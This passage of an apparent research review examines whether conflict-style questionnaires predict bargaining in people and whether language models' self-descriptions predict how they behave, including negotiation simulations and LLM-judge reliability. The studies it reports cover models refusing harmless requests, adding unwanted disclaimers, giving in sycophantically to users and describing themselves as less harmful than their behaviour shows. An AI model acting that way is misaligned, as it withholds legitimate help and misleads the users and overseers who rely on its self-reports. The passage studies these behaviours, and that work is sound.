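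People in these studies also described themselves as more constructive and less destructive than a typical person, though less constructive than an ideal one. Miller (2014), in *The Negotiation Style*, found a much larger gap of this kind among Israeli negotiators. Half of them named collaborating as their style, but only 2.6 percent of the sample negotiated that way, and competing and accommodating were the most common styles in practice. Stated and practiced style did not correlate. Part of the gap may come from the situation rather than vanity. Collaborating requires a partner willing to share information, and a negotiator who means to collaborate may end up fighting or giving in when the partner won't.

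The most detailed comparison of TKI scores with bargaining comes from Ma, who studied 200 business students in Beijing. The communication researcher Deanna Womack had objected that a style score may correlate poorly with behavior in any single dispute, because situation and personality both affect how people handle conflict. To address this, Ma had each student take part in three simulated negotiations and averaged the results. One was over the price of a used car. Another was over the price of a piston, with the option of adding a free advertisement to the deal. In the most complex, a publisher and an author's representative negotiated eight issues in a book contract.

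The students wrote down their planned first offers before negotiating. Afterwards they rated how much they had tried to find solutions that benefited both sides, and their opponents rated how assertive they had been. Ma also recorded each student's profit. The five style scores and these four measures give 20 correlations, all between −0.10 and 0.12. Students with high competing scores did not make noticeably tougher first offers (0.07), get higher assertiveness ratings from their opponents (−0.02) or earn more (0.02). A sample of 200 would usually detect a correlation of 0.2, so any real effects were probably small.

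Averaging can also hide a style's effects. A competing style might help in the used-car haggle but hurt in the book contract, where the parties gain by trading issues, and the two effects would cancel out. Profit also depends on the opponent, and even the planned first offer correlated with profit at only 0.15. But neither problem explains why competing scores failed to predict the first offers, which the students had planned before meeting their opponents.

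Ma (2007), in *Conflict management styles as indicators of behavioral pattern in business negotiation*, put Canadian and Chinese participants through three simulated negotiations and found that their style scores predicted behavior in Canada but not in China. Perhaps Chinese negotiators adapt more to the situation, or perhaps a questionnaire that two Americans wrote for American managers measures style less accurately among Chinese participants. In either case, a link between scores and behavior in one population may not appear in another.

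The much stronger correlations in this literature are usually between two things that the same person reports. Marinita (2026) surveyed 52 people in Romanian business and found a correlation of 0.58 between an orientation toward deals that benefit both sides and perceived success in negotiating. In Ma's Beijing data, collaborating scores correlated with actual profit at 0.08. Students' ratings of their own efforts to find mutual gains correlated with their satisfaction at 0.45, but with their profit at only 0.10. People who like to see themselves as collaborative negotiators may also be inclined to believe that their approach succeeds.

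### Testing the dual-concern model without a questionnaire

The weak results for the TKI don't refute the dual-concern model, because people can misjudge their own style and still act on the two concerns. Experimenters can test the model without relying on self-description by changing the concerns directly and observing how people behave.

The most important prediction is that caring about the other side leads to better deals for both only when negotiators also resist yielding, meaning that they are unwilling to lower their own goals. In the union's talks over hours and wages, meeting halfway gave each side 50 points and trading the issues gave each 60. Suppose both sides care about each other and each would settle for 45. They will probably take the halfway deal and be satisfied. If each instead insists on at least 55, they will reject the halfway deal, and because they still want a deal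 that suits the other side, they have reason to keep looking until they find the trade. If they insist on 55 and don't care about each other, they are more likely to use threats.

In *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000) tested the dual-concern model against Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition, in which a cooperative motive is enough to improve the talks whatever the resistance to yielding. Their meta-analysis pooled 28 studies that compared prosocial negotiators, who care about both sides' outcomes, with egoistic ones, who care about their own. As the dual-concern model predicts, the prosocial negotiators contended less, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes, except when resistance to yielding was low.

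The evidence is less decisive than it may sound, because prosocial motives also helped in studies where resistance to yielding was unknown. Defenders of the model can argue that most people resist yielding somewhat without prompting. But Deutsch's simpler theory predicts the same result, so the case for the dual-concern model depends on what happens when resistance is low. The effects also varied with how researchers recruited participants, whether the study had been published, and how researchers treated pairs that reached no deal. Leaving out those pairs makes whichever motive causes more failures look better than it is.

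Individual experiments give some idea of how motives affect the deal. O'Connor (1997), in *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, found that cooperative pairs exchanged information as they worked toward a settlement, while individualistic pairs shared little. Cooperative pairs that exchanged more information understood the other side's interests more accurately, which helped on issues that the parties could trade against each other. On issues where both sides wanted the same thing, the outcome depended largely on the first offers, so negotiators could fail to settle on the option they both preferred.

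In *Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups*, Beersma and De Dreu used rewards to change motives in three-person talks about a joint venture. Groups with team incentives reached more integrative agreements than groups with individual incentives. The incentives changed behavior, but it is unclear whether they changed concern for others, because even a completely selfish member wants the team to do well when the reward depends on the team's result.

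Other researchers measure motives that people bring to a negotiation. In *Social Motives in Negotiation*, the experimenters formed pairs by social value orientation, a measure of how people weigh another person's payoff against their own when they choose between allocations. Some pairs were prosocial, some were mainly self-interested and some were mixed. In all of them, high joint gains went with sharing more information about priorities and contending less, but the pairs differed in the other tactics they used to reach those gains. De Dreu reports that prosocial people and people who score high on agreeableness concede more in negotiations. Lasting dispositions therefore affect bargaining, which fits Kabanoff's finding that personality measures did better than the TKI.

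The meta-analysis supports only part of the five-style grid. The behaviors it measured were contending and problem solving, which correspond to competing and collaborating. It did not test whether low concern for both sides produces avoiding, or whether compromising is a separate style. Sorenson and colleagues examined all five styles, with mixed results. There is good evidence that the two concerns jointly affect how people bargain, but much less that they sort people into five types.

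### Is prediction the wrong test?

Defenders of the TKI can reply that it is meant to help people reflect on their habits, not to forecast their behavior. In *Empowering Students to Create and Claim Value*, Brown describes using it this way in law school. Many law students who choose negotiation classes are uncomfortable claiming value, or winning a larger share for their own side. Brown uses the TKI to make them more aware of this part of bargaining and more comfortable with it. For that purpose, a profile only needs to start a useful conversation, and a student who disagrees with it may learn as much as one who accepts it.

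Kelly, in *Conflict Style is not a Label*, argues that styles can change with time and context, and that organizations that measure them only once are treating them as fixed traits. A mismatch between a score and later conduct could even be a good sign, since effective training should make an old score inaccurate. Changing styles could account for some of the gap in Kabanoff's study, because a year of business school may well change how people argue. They do not explain the results for the plywood workers, who answered everything in one sitting, or for Ma's students, who took the TKI before they negotiated.

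The training defense also doesn't justify advising individuals from their scores alone. Advice such as "you rely too much on accommodating" is a claim about conduct, so it may be wrong for the person who receives it if the score doesn't track conduct. Half of Miller's negotiators called themselves collaborators, and a questionnaire that agreed with them would have taught them little. A trainer can reasonably use the TKI to introduce the five styles, but diagnosing an individual requires other evidence, such as a recording of that person negotiating.

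Suppose an employer knows only that a job candidate scored above the median on competing. If scores were unrelated to behavior, the candidate would have a 50 percent chance of also being above the median in competitive behavior. The correlation of 0.07 that Ma found between competing scores and first offers would raise that chance to about 52 percent, assuming both are normally distributed. The 7 percent of variance explained in the plywood plant corresponds to a correlation of 0.26 and a chance of about 58 percent, but that study measured what workers said they would do. Competing is also the only style whose score predicted behavior in Johnson and Hall's role-play. A language model's description of itself would therefore not have to be very accurate to predict its behavior as well as people's scores predict theirs.

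## Do models' self-descriptions predict their behavior?

No published study compares a model's TKI scores with its bargaining, so the closest evidence comes from studies that used questionnaires about other traits. Most of these studies found little connection between how models describe themselves and how they act. The main exception used questions about one specific behavior and left them in the conversation while the model did the task.

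### Personality scores and behavioral tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation (control over one's own behavior). The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, they were told that some of the 32 cards brought rewards and others penalties, and they chose how many to turn over. They matched words to social groups, which tested for stereotypes, and rated their confidence in their answers to factual questions. They also judged moral dilemmas before and after a user stated the opposite opinion, and switching to the user's side counted as sycophancy.

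Research on people predicts the direction of many of the links between these traits and the tasks. More agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more. About 24 percent of the links were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those ran in the predicted direction, close to the 50 percent that coin flips would give. Chance alone would make about 5 percent of links significant at the usual threshold, so the scores had some relation to behavior. But a high agreeableness score did not indicate whether a model would give in to users more or less often. Qwen3-235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction.

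When told to be agreeable, models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but in most versions of the experiment they changed their moral judgments about as often as before. Telling them to be self-controlled raised their self-regulation scores but didn't noticeably change how they played the card game.

These results are less damaging because personality questionnaires also predict specific acts poorly in people. Such correlations rarely exceed 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by nearly the same team. As with the conflict questionnaires, a fairer test would ask about the same behavior that the researchers then observe.

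### Matching the questions to the behavior

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, built such a test from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote 155 statements so that each described the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about taking the perspective of someone who has upset you became one about advising other people to do so. They then used each statement to generate 16 short scenarios. In each scenario, a user asks for advice on a choice between two options, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. After human checks, 2,262 scenarios remained.

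The researchers had 25 models rate their agreement with the statements. The models also answered each scenario 20 times in their own words, and Gemini 3 Flash sorted the answers by the option they recommended. To compare these answers with the self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70 percent of human raters agreed, because a model may recommend an obviously right option regardless of its general tendency.

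All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence of a mismatch, because a self-rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of impulsive recommendations, and that share also depends on how tempting the scenarios make the impulsive option. Comparing the models' rankings avoids this problem, but models that rated themselves as more impulsive than others frequently didn't recommend impulsive options more often. Individual models also didn't reliably follow the statements they agreed with most, and for several traits, stronger agreement went with less of the matching behavior.

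In one scenario, a colleague is spreading lies about the user, whose office dislikes confrontation. Of the human raters, 80 percent preferred confronting the colleague immediately, while Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go, which corresponds to avoiding on the five-style grid. But the advice a model gives may not predict how it negotiates, just as a lawyer who urges clients to settle may bargain hard on their behalf.

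Questionnaires written for people may also ask models about the wrong things, such as parties, and miss habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such habits and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. A statistical analysis of the answers identified five traits. Coefficient alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait, far above the TKI's average of about 0.6, although averaging over many runs helps raise it.

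Contreras measured behavior by having the models answer 20 ordinary user requests five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of those answers on the same five traits.

| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report vs. human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 |
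| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 |
| Deference | stays in scope and withholds judgment | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses unclear requests | −0.14 |

The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the human ratings does not explain a figure this low, since it would still have allowed correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. Three language models also rated the answers, and their scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 on average, so the raters were seeing real differences between models. They saw differences in guardedness most reliably, but self-reports did not predict those differences. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded.

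For verbosity, the correlation of 0.40 is 71 percent of the highest that the noise would allow. It is very uncertain because only 25 models were tested, and its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity hardly correlated with how many words a model wrote (0.12), so the raters may have been reacting more to unrequested extras than to length. Contreras suggests that self-reports did better on verbosity because it is easy to observe and carries little moral weight, whereas training may lead any model to call itself careful.

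Models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference was barely significant, so it may not hold up. If it does, a researcher who relied only on LLM judges could conclude that self-report predicts responsiveness well, even though people reading the same answers would disagree.

### Same conversation or separate ones

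Kocielnik and colleagues got the best results from self-reports by asking about one behavior at a time. They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform it in a specific setting. An item based on this theory asks whether respondents intend to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, whereas a personality item might ask whether they are cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

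The study covered 11 models and the same kinds of task as *The Personality Illusion*. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, which asked about opposite approaches. For the moral dilemmas, one version was about relying on one's own judgment and the other about deferring when unsure. The researchers combined these versions with different system prompts, random seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 54 conditions per model. They then correlated each model's answers with its behavior across the conditions. The prompts did not tell the models to act on their answers.

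When the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation was 0.40, within the range for human intentions. For Big Five scores, the correlation on the same tasks was no higher than 0.07. The 0.40 average excludes the stereotype task, where the correlation was negative. Including that task lowers the average to 0.25. The researchers had expected the negative correlation because the task is meant to capture associations that a respondent doesn't deliberately control.

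They then ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. The last column below gives the correlation between a model's behavior with the questionnaire in the same conversation and without it.

| Task | Self-report vs. behavior, one conversation | Self-report vs. behavior, separate | Behavior with vs. without questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
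| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-description and behavior disappeared because the behavior changed. The models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in both arrangements (0.59). But a model that has just answered questions about an approach tends to adopt it without being asked. When those questions were not in the conversation, how often a model gave in to the user was unrelated to how often it had given in with them present, so there was no stable behavior for its answers to predict. In Qwen3-235B the pattern almost reversed (−0.96).

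For honesty, most of the link between self-report and behavior remained because the models' confidence ratings depended less on the questionnaire. In the stereotype task, behavior hardly changed, probably because training had already fixed the associations. A link remained there too, but the self-reports were misleading, since models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. For risk-taking, the link was weak to begin with, and the drop could be due to chance.

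The correlation between self-descriptions and behavior also disappeared for most individual models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.75 in one conversation, 0.65 in separate ones) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.38 and 0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the correlation for any of the other nine.

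These correlations concern changes within one model, not differences between models. A company that has already chosen a model for its purchasing agent may want to know whether the agent's answers shift when its behavior does, but a company still choosing among three needs to know whether the model with the toughest self-description will bargain hardest. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between their models' self-reports went along with differences in behavior, and they consider self-report useful for choosing a model. However, they compared 11 models, and the two studies that compared 25 found little support for this.

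### Why don't the two match?

The idea that models' self-descriptions fail to match their behavior because the questions borrow human concepts is now much less convincing. If that were the main cause, questions about refusals and disclaimers should have predicted behavior much better than questions about personality, but for four of the five traits in Contreras's study they didn't predict it at all. Those questions still asked what a model tends to do in general, though, so specificity may matter more than whether a question was written for people or for models. Specificity isn't sufficient either, since the link between self-description and behavior disappeared for sycophancy even though the questions asked about the exact behavior the task tested.

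A second explanation is that training shapes what models say about themselves separately from what they do. Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterwards, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less on most traits. Training can reward a pleasant self-description whether or not it matches how the model behaves in other conversations.

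The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their actual behavior at 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behavior just as well (0.28), and the average of what other models predicted about themselves correlated better (0.35).

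Most of a model's self-description therefore seems to be a general picture of AI assistants, which it could have learned from text about them. Models also describe themselves favorably, putting their own rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. The self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably more accurate than those of much smaller models in the study.

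The third explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with text already in the conversation. A language model bases each reply on everything before it, so its own questionnaire answers can act like a mild instruction. This accounts for the sycophancy result and is compatible with the second explanation, since training may determine a model's answers in a fresh conversation, and those answers may then affect its later behavior if they remain in its context.

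Part of the gap may also come from forcing models to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. When the models could also answer that the two values were equal or that it depended, they did so in at least 48 percent of the abstract comparisons. With these answers excluded, the rankings predicted forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained to rank the values.

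The TKI has no neutral option, so it counts an arbitrary pick as a preference. A version that let models skip comparisons they have no view on might predict bargaining better, although a negotiating agent does eventually have to accept an offer, refuse it or leave.

These explanations don't rule out accurate self-description. Models fine-tuned to behave in a new way can sometimes describe that behavior without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced this ability with a very small change to a model, but found that it was specific to each task. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior. This improved some predictions but also changed the behavior, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

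### From these traits to conflict styles

None of the four studies that compared questionnaires with behavior had models bargain. The sycophancy task comes closest, because adopting the user's opinion resembles accommodating. But the model had no payoff to lose by agreeing, while an agent that gives in on price costs its user money.

A fifth study comes closer to the dual-concern model. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which a player's interest can conflict with the group's, for example when contributing to a shared fund or using a shared resource. The researchers used the models' moves to estimate how much weight each model put on its own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated these weights from 15 standard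 tests, whose choices were designed to isolate one preference at a time.

The first two weights are close to the two concerns in the dual-concern model. The weights from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but what the researchers inferred from one game helped predict moves in the others. The link between games gives the dual-concern model some support, because it suggests that something like a stable level of concern affects what models do. The test results cast doubt on questionnaires, because if choices between payoffs fail to predict play, statements about how one usually handles conflict seem unlikely to do better. The players in these games decide how much to give or take but don't negotiate terms, so even this study is indirect evidence about bargaining.

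The TKI asks about conflicts in general, so it is more like the personality questionnaires that failed to predict behavior than the specific questions that worked. Asking the chair-buying agent whether it intends to raise its offer if the seller refuses $80 would be a better way to predict what it will do.

Suppose the agent takes the TKI just before the talks, picks mostly collaborating statements and then bargains collaboratively. If its answers are still in the conversation, they may have caused the behavior, and the agent may act differently in ordinary use, without the questionnaire. Holding the talks in a new conversation removes that influence but not the purchasing prompt's. If the prompt shapes both the answers and the offers, the TKI will seem to predict behavior even though reading the prompt would have been enough. The persona experiments suggest a worse possibility, that the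 prompt changes the answers much more than the offers.

An agent also may not bargain consistently enough for any questionnaire to predict its behavior. Much of the conversation comes from the other side, so bargaining could be as changeable as sycophancy. But the agent's outside option and the value of each possible deal stay fixed in its prompt, which may keep its limits steady from one negotiation to the next. No study has established which influence is stronger.

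Self-descriptions may predict some styles better than others. If nearly every model's self-description is collaborative, that description will do little to distinguish between models. A competitive self-description would be unusual and could therefore be more informative. This is a guess based on traits such as guardedness, though it fits what Johnson and Hall found for competing in their role-play.

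Weak prediction alone doesn't show that models lack conflict styles. The average correlation of 0.09 in Contreras's study is about as low as those Ma found between students' TKI scores and their bargaining, and few people would conclude that the students had no styles. It is more unusual that another model's self-description can predict a model's behavior at least as well as the model's own. If that holds for conflict styles too, the chair company could give the TKI to a different model and learn just as much about how its agent will bargain.

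## Which styles appear in what agents say?

Researchers can label what an agent says during a conflict instead of asking it to describe itself. Reading thousands of messages takes a long time, so they usually use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the text and picks the category that fits from a list. Researchers have done this with models' answers to value dilemmas and with simulated disputes. The models' text often looks more cooperative than people's, but part of the difference comes from the design of the studies.

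### Collaborating answers to Indonesian dilemmas

The questions in *Pancasila-Dilemmas* come from articles that the Indonesian news site Kompas published in 2024. GPT-4o picked out headlines about value conflicts and turned the articles into questions, each with a short scenario and four possible courses of action. After two native speakers proofread the questions, 1,834 remained. The researchers then recruited 185 Indonesians and had five of them answer each question.

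GPT-4o-mini tagged every option with one of the five TKI modes. In 92 percent of the questions, the four options had four different modes. People chose among these options, and their answers were spread fairly evenly across the modes. The models' answers were mostly collaborating, but they came from a separate test in which the models wrote freely and saw no options.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. People could collaborate only when one of the options allowed it, whereas a model writing freely can collaborate every time. If each mode was missing from a fifth of the questions, someone choosing at random would get 20 percent of each mode, and someone who took every collaborating option would reach only 80 percent. The human figures also combine the choices of 185 people, so they could look balanced even if each person had a strong style. And the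 prompt told the models to answer as Indonesian citizens who practise values such as unity, democracy and social justice, which may have encouraged them to look for consensus.

When the models had to choose from the same four options, their answers were more like people's. GPT-5.4, which was among the models that leaned most toward collaborating in free text, picked the most popular human answer in 71 percent of the questions. SeaLLMs-v3-7B and Sahabat-AI, the two regional models whose written answers had a more human mix of styles, picked it in 63 and 68 percent. A model can therefore have a more human mix of styles than another model and still disagree with people more often about particular cases.

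The researchers' tags also stretch the TKI's definitions by describing competing as enforcing strict rules and accommodating as prioritizing empathy. On the TKI, competing means pursuing one's own concerns, and an official who enforces a planning rule isn't necessarily doing that. The researchers report no human check of the tags. With no opponent and no payoff, an agent also gives up nothing by proposing that everyone sit down together.

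### Disputes over a basketball jersey

Two other studies gave the models an opponent. Both use a collection of human disputes described in *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025). More than 4,000 people from over 75 countries took part, most of them in pairs, with one playing a buyer and the other a seller. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller insists the listing was accurate and all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate over a refund, the two reviews and who should apologize.

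Each participant divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each mattered to them. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how well the settlement matched those priorities, or a fixed $0.70 if they reached no deal. The dispute can be integrative, for example when the buyer mostly wants the money and the seller mostly wants the review taken down.

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 of the human dialogues with disputes between two copies of the same model. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports a second comparison by much the same team. In both, each agent's prompt contained 15 adjectives describing a Big Five personality, and the mix of personalities matched that of the human participants.

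The researchers used a scheme based on interests, rights and power, which William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg proposed in 1988, instead of the five conflict styles. It distinguishes three ways of trying to settle a dispute: discussing what each side needs, arguing about who is right, and using threats. An LLM judge split each message into short statements and gave each statement one of nine labels.

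| Label | Group | Example from the jersey dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | cooperative | offering a partial refund |
| Concession | cooperative | agreeing to a refund after refusing one |
| Interests | cooperative | recognizing that the gift was for a sick nephew |
| Positive expectations | cooperative | saying that both sides want to settle this |
| Facts | neutral | asking what the listing said |
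| Procedural | neutral | asking to talk about the problem |
| Rights | competitive | citing a no-refunds policy |
| Power | competitive | threatening to post more bad reviews |
| Residual | none | thanks, apologies and short replies such as "OK" |

These labels don't correspond directly to conflict styles. A seller who gives in and grants a full refund is accommodating, while one who asks why the buyer needs the refund may be collaborating, but both statements are labeled cooperative. Compromising and avoiding have no labels of their own, though the researchers separately recorded whether anyone walked away. The labels also don't depend on the size of an offer. An offer to refund $1 on a $75 jersey counts as a proposal and is therefore labeled cooperative.

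### What the two comparisons found

The 2025 study covered four models, with 250 dialogues for each. It compared the mix of labels in pairs of dialogues on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Two human dialogues differed by 0.127 on average. The strategy gap in the table is how far the average difference between a model's dialogue and a human one is from 0.127. The last column shows how much a model's anger, as scored by a separate classifier, exceeded the human average of 0.286 on a scale from 0 to 1.

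| Speakers | Disputes ending in a walkout | Average rounds | Strategy gap | Extra anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 0.103 | 0.183 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 | 0.125 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 0.102 | 0.212 |

Claude's mix of strategies was by far the closest to people's. Claude also expressed the most anger, more than twice the human average, yet its disputes almost never ended in a walkout. Gemini's disputes failed most often, so judging the dialogues by their emotional tone could have been misleading.

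Counting words was not a good substitute for labelling strategies either. Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a program that counts words in categories such as power, politeness and belonging. Claude's strategies were closer to people's than any other model's were, but its use of these words was slightly further from people's. The models' word scores were all similar, so this is weak evidence, but the paper reasonably concludes that surface wording may not fully capture a strategy.

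The 2026 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini also looked at how speakers responded to each other. An escalation was a competitive reply to a statement that wasn't competitive, and a de-escalation was the reverse. People mostly began with facts and moved on to interests, proposals and concessions. The models tended to make proposals from the start and to make concessions earlier than people did. They also returned cooperative statements more consistently, whereas people were more flexible and more often answered one competitive statement with another.

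Claude again came closest to people because it used more facts than the other models did. But it de-escalated much more consistently than people did. GPT-4o mini escalated readily and appealed to its rights throughout the dispute. Gemini had the narrowest range: it made many proposals and many threats or accusations, but no statements about shared goals.

Some of the contrast with people may come from the prompt, which told the agents to negotiate over at least three issues and to offer a trade-off, such as a compromise or concession, whenever they rejected an offer. The agents were partly following instructions when they made so many proposals and concessions. The differences between models are more informative because all three had these instructions.

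The mix of strategies hardly varied with the assigned personality, yet more agreeable agents scored lower in all three models, by between 2.5 and 4.5 points out of 100 for each unit of agreeableness. Among people, agreeableness had no significant effect on the score. The agreeable agents were presumably accepting worse terms, which a count of proposals and concessions doesn't measure.

### The same offer in two tones

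Suppose the chair-buying agent has offered $81 and the seller asks for more. The agent could reply, "Thank you for being so open about your costs. I'd love to find something that works for both of us, and $81 a chair is what we can offer." Or it could reply, "Still $81." In both replies, the agent repeats its offer and doesn't ask about delivery dates or anything else the two sides could trade. But an LLM judge that had to choose one of the five styles would probably label the first reply collaborating and the second competing.

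The interests-rights-power scheme wouldn't solve the problem. A judge could split the warm message into a statement about interests, a positive expectation and a proposal, which are all cooperative. The curt message contains only a proposal, so it is also entirely cooperative. The labels wouldn't show that the agent is refusing to move.

In one of Claude's jersey disputes, the seller's tone becomes angrier as it moves toward a concession. In one message, the seller says it is sorry about the nephew but cannot apologize, and offers only that both sides remove their reviews. The classifier gave this message an anger score of 0.15. In its next message, which scored 0.96, the seller complains about how much business it has lost because of the buyer's review, then says for the first time that it might apologize.

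Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, found that holding firm and sounding kind often go together. The study tested 60 models in conversations where a user pressed for something the model shouldn't give, such as agreement that 5 × 9 is 54 or a doctor's note for a sick day the user had not taken. It labeled whether the model gave in separately from how it responded. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of the consequences and offer an alternative. In the second set of conversations, they gave in 7 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for OpenAI's models and 44 percent for Google's. A judge that treated sympathy as a sign of accommodating would have misread many of those replies. Parikh also cites a study by Alnasser and colleagues in which most of the models' apologies accompanied a refusal to withdraw a claim.

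These users were making demands rather than bargaining, and the models lost nothing by giving in. The study does show that researchers can label substance and manner separately. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), which examined how models respond when two personas with equal authority give conflicting instructions, made a similar distinction. Its judge recorded separately whether a reply acknowledged the conflict and whether it took a side or compromised. In studies of bargaining, researchers could label the tone of a message and use the offers to determine what the agent gave up.

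### How far can we trust an LLM judge?

The human check in the jersey studies was weaker than it first appears. Three annotators first labelled 25 human dialogues themselves, but they often disagreed. The researchers then asked them whether each of GPT-4o's labels was correct. On that question the annotators agreed well, scoring at least 0.81 for every label on a measure that allows for some answers being much more common than others. The final judges were right 81 percent of the time in both studies.

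It is easier to agree that a suggested label is acceptable than to choose the same label independently. The accepted labels also became the answer key, so where two labels were defensible, the judge's choice was more likely to end up in the key. The annotators also checked only human dialogues, but the studies drew conclusions about models, whose messages are longer and tidier.

That difference in style can greatly affect how accurately a model codes negotiations, as Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024) found in *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts*. Claude 2 correctly labelled 96 percent of invented sentences written as perfect examples of 19 negotiation codes. On real transcripts, which are full of broken and ambiguous sentences, it matched the human coders only 30 percent of the time. The researchers then switched to a scheme with 13 codes and put five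 human-coded transcripts in the prompt, which raised agreement to 70 percent. Further adjustments and a newer model raised it to 73 percent. On transcripts from other role-plays, agreement was 65 percent.

Current models would probably do better, and not every mismatch was the model's error. New coders reviewed 100 of the disagreements without knowing which label came from the model, and they chose the model's label 68 percent of the time. If they were right, the model's accuracy was about 91 percent (the 73 percent that matched, plus 68 percent of the remaining 27).

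Friedman and colleagues also had to drop the codes for lying, leaving information out and extreme opening offers, because nobody can identify these without knowing the facts of the case. The same applies to conflict styles. When the chair-buying agent calls $81 its best price, a judge can't check whether that is true without also having the agent's limit and outside option.

High agreement between two judges can also be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. *The Company You Keep* (2026), a study of how models respond to users with manipulative or callous traits, had GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label the same replies, and they agreed on 89 percent. But both labelled most replies "corrective", so they would have agreed on about 73 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges differed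 most over mixed replies, with Claude labelling 116 replies "ambivalent" and GPT-4o only 39.

The same problem would arise with conflict styles. If two judges labeled messages at random, each choosing "collaborating" 75 percent of the time and the other four styles equally often, they would still agree on about 58 percent of the messages. Judges are most likely to differ on mixed messages, such as a polite refusal to concede.

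### Does the judge share the speaker's idea of collaboration?

Even perfect agreement between judges wouldn't show that their labels are correct, because they could all make the same mistake. AI companies train their models on similar ideas of a good reply, so a model acting as judge may mistake an assistant's usual manner for collaboration. GPT-4.1 labelled every dialogue in the 2025 jersey study, including its own, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers of other OpenAI models in *Pancasila-Dilemmas*.

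A simple precaution is to use a judge from another company. *Silent Arbitration* did this, choosing DeepSeek-v3.2 after comparing five candidates on 120 replies. Parikh used six judges, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then removed one company's judges at a time. The differences in manner between the companies' models remained, which is good evidence that the judges were not just favoring their own company's models. For example, Anthropic's models still stood out for naming users' feelings without Anthropic's judges.

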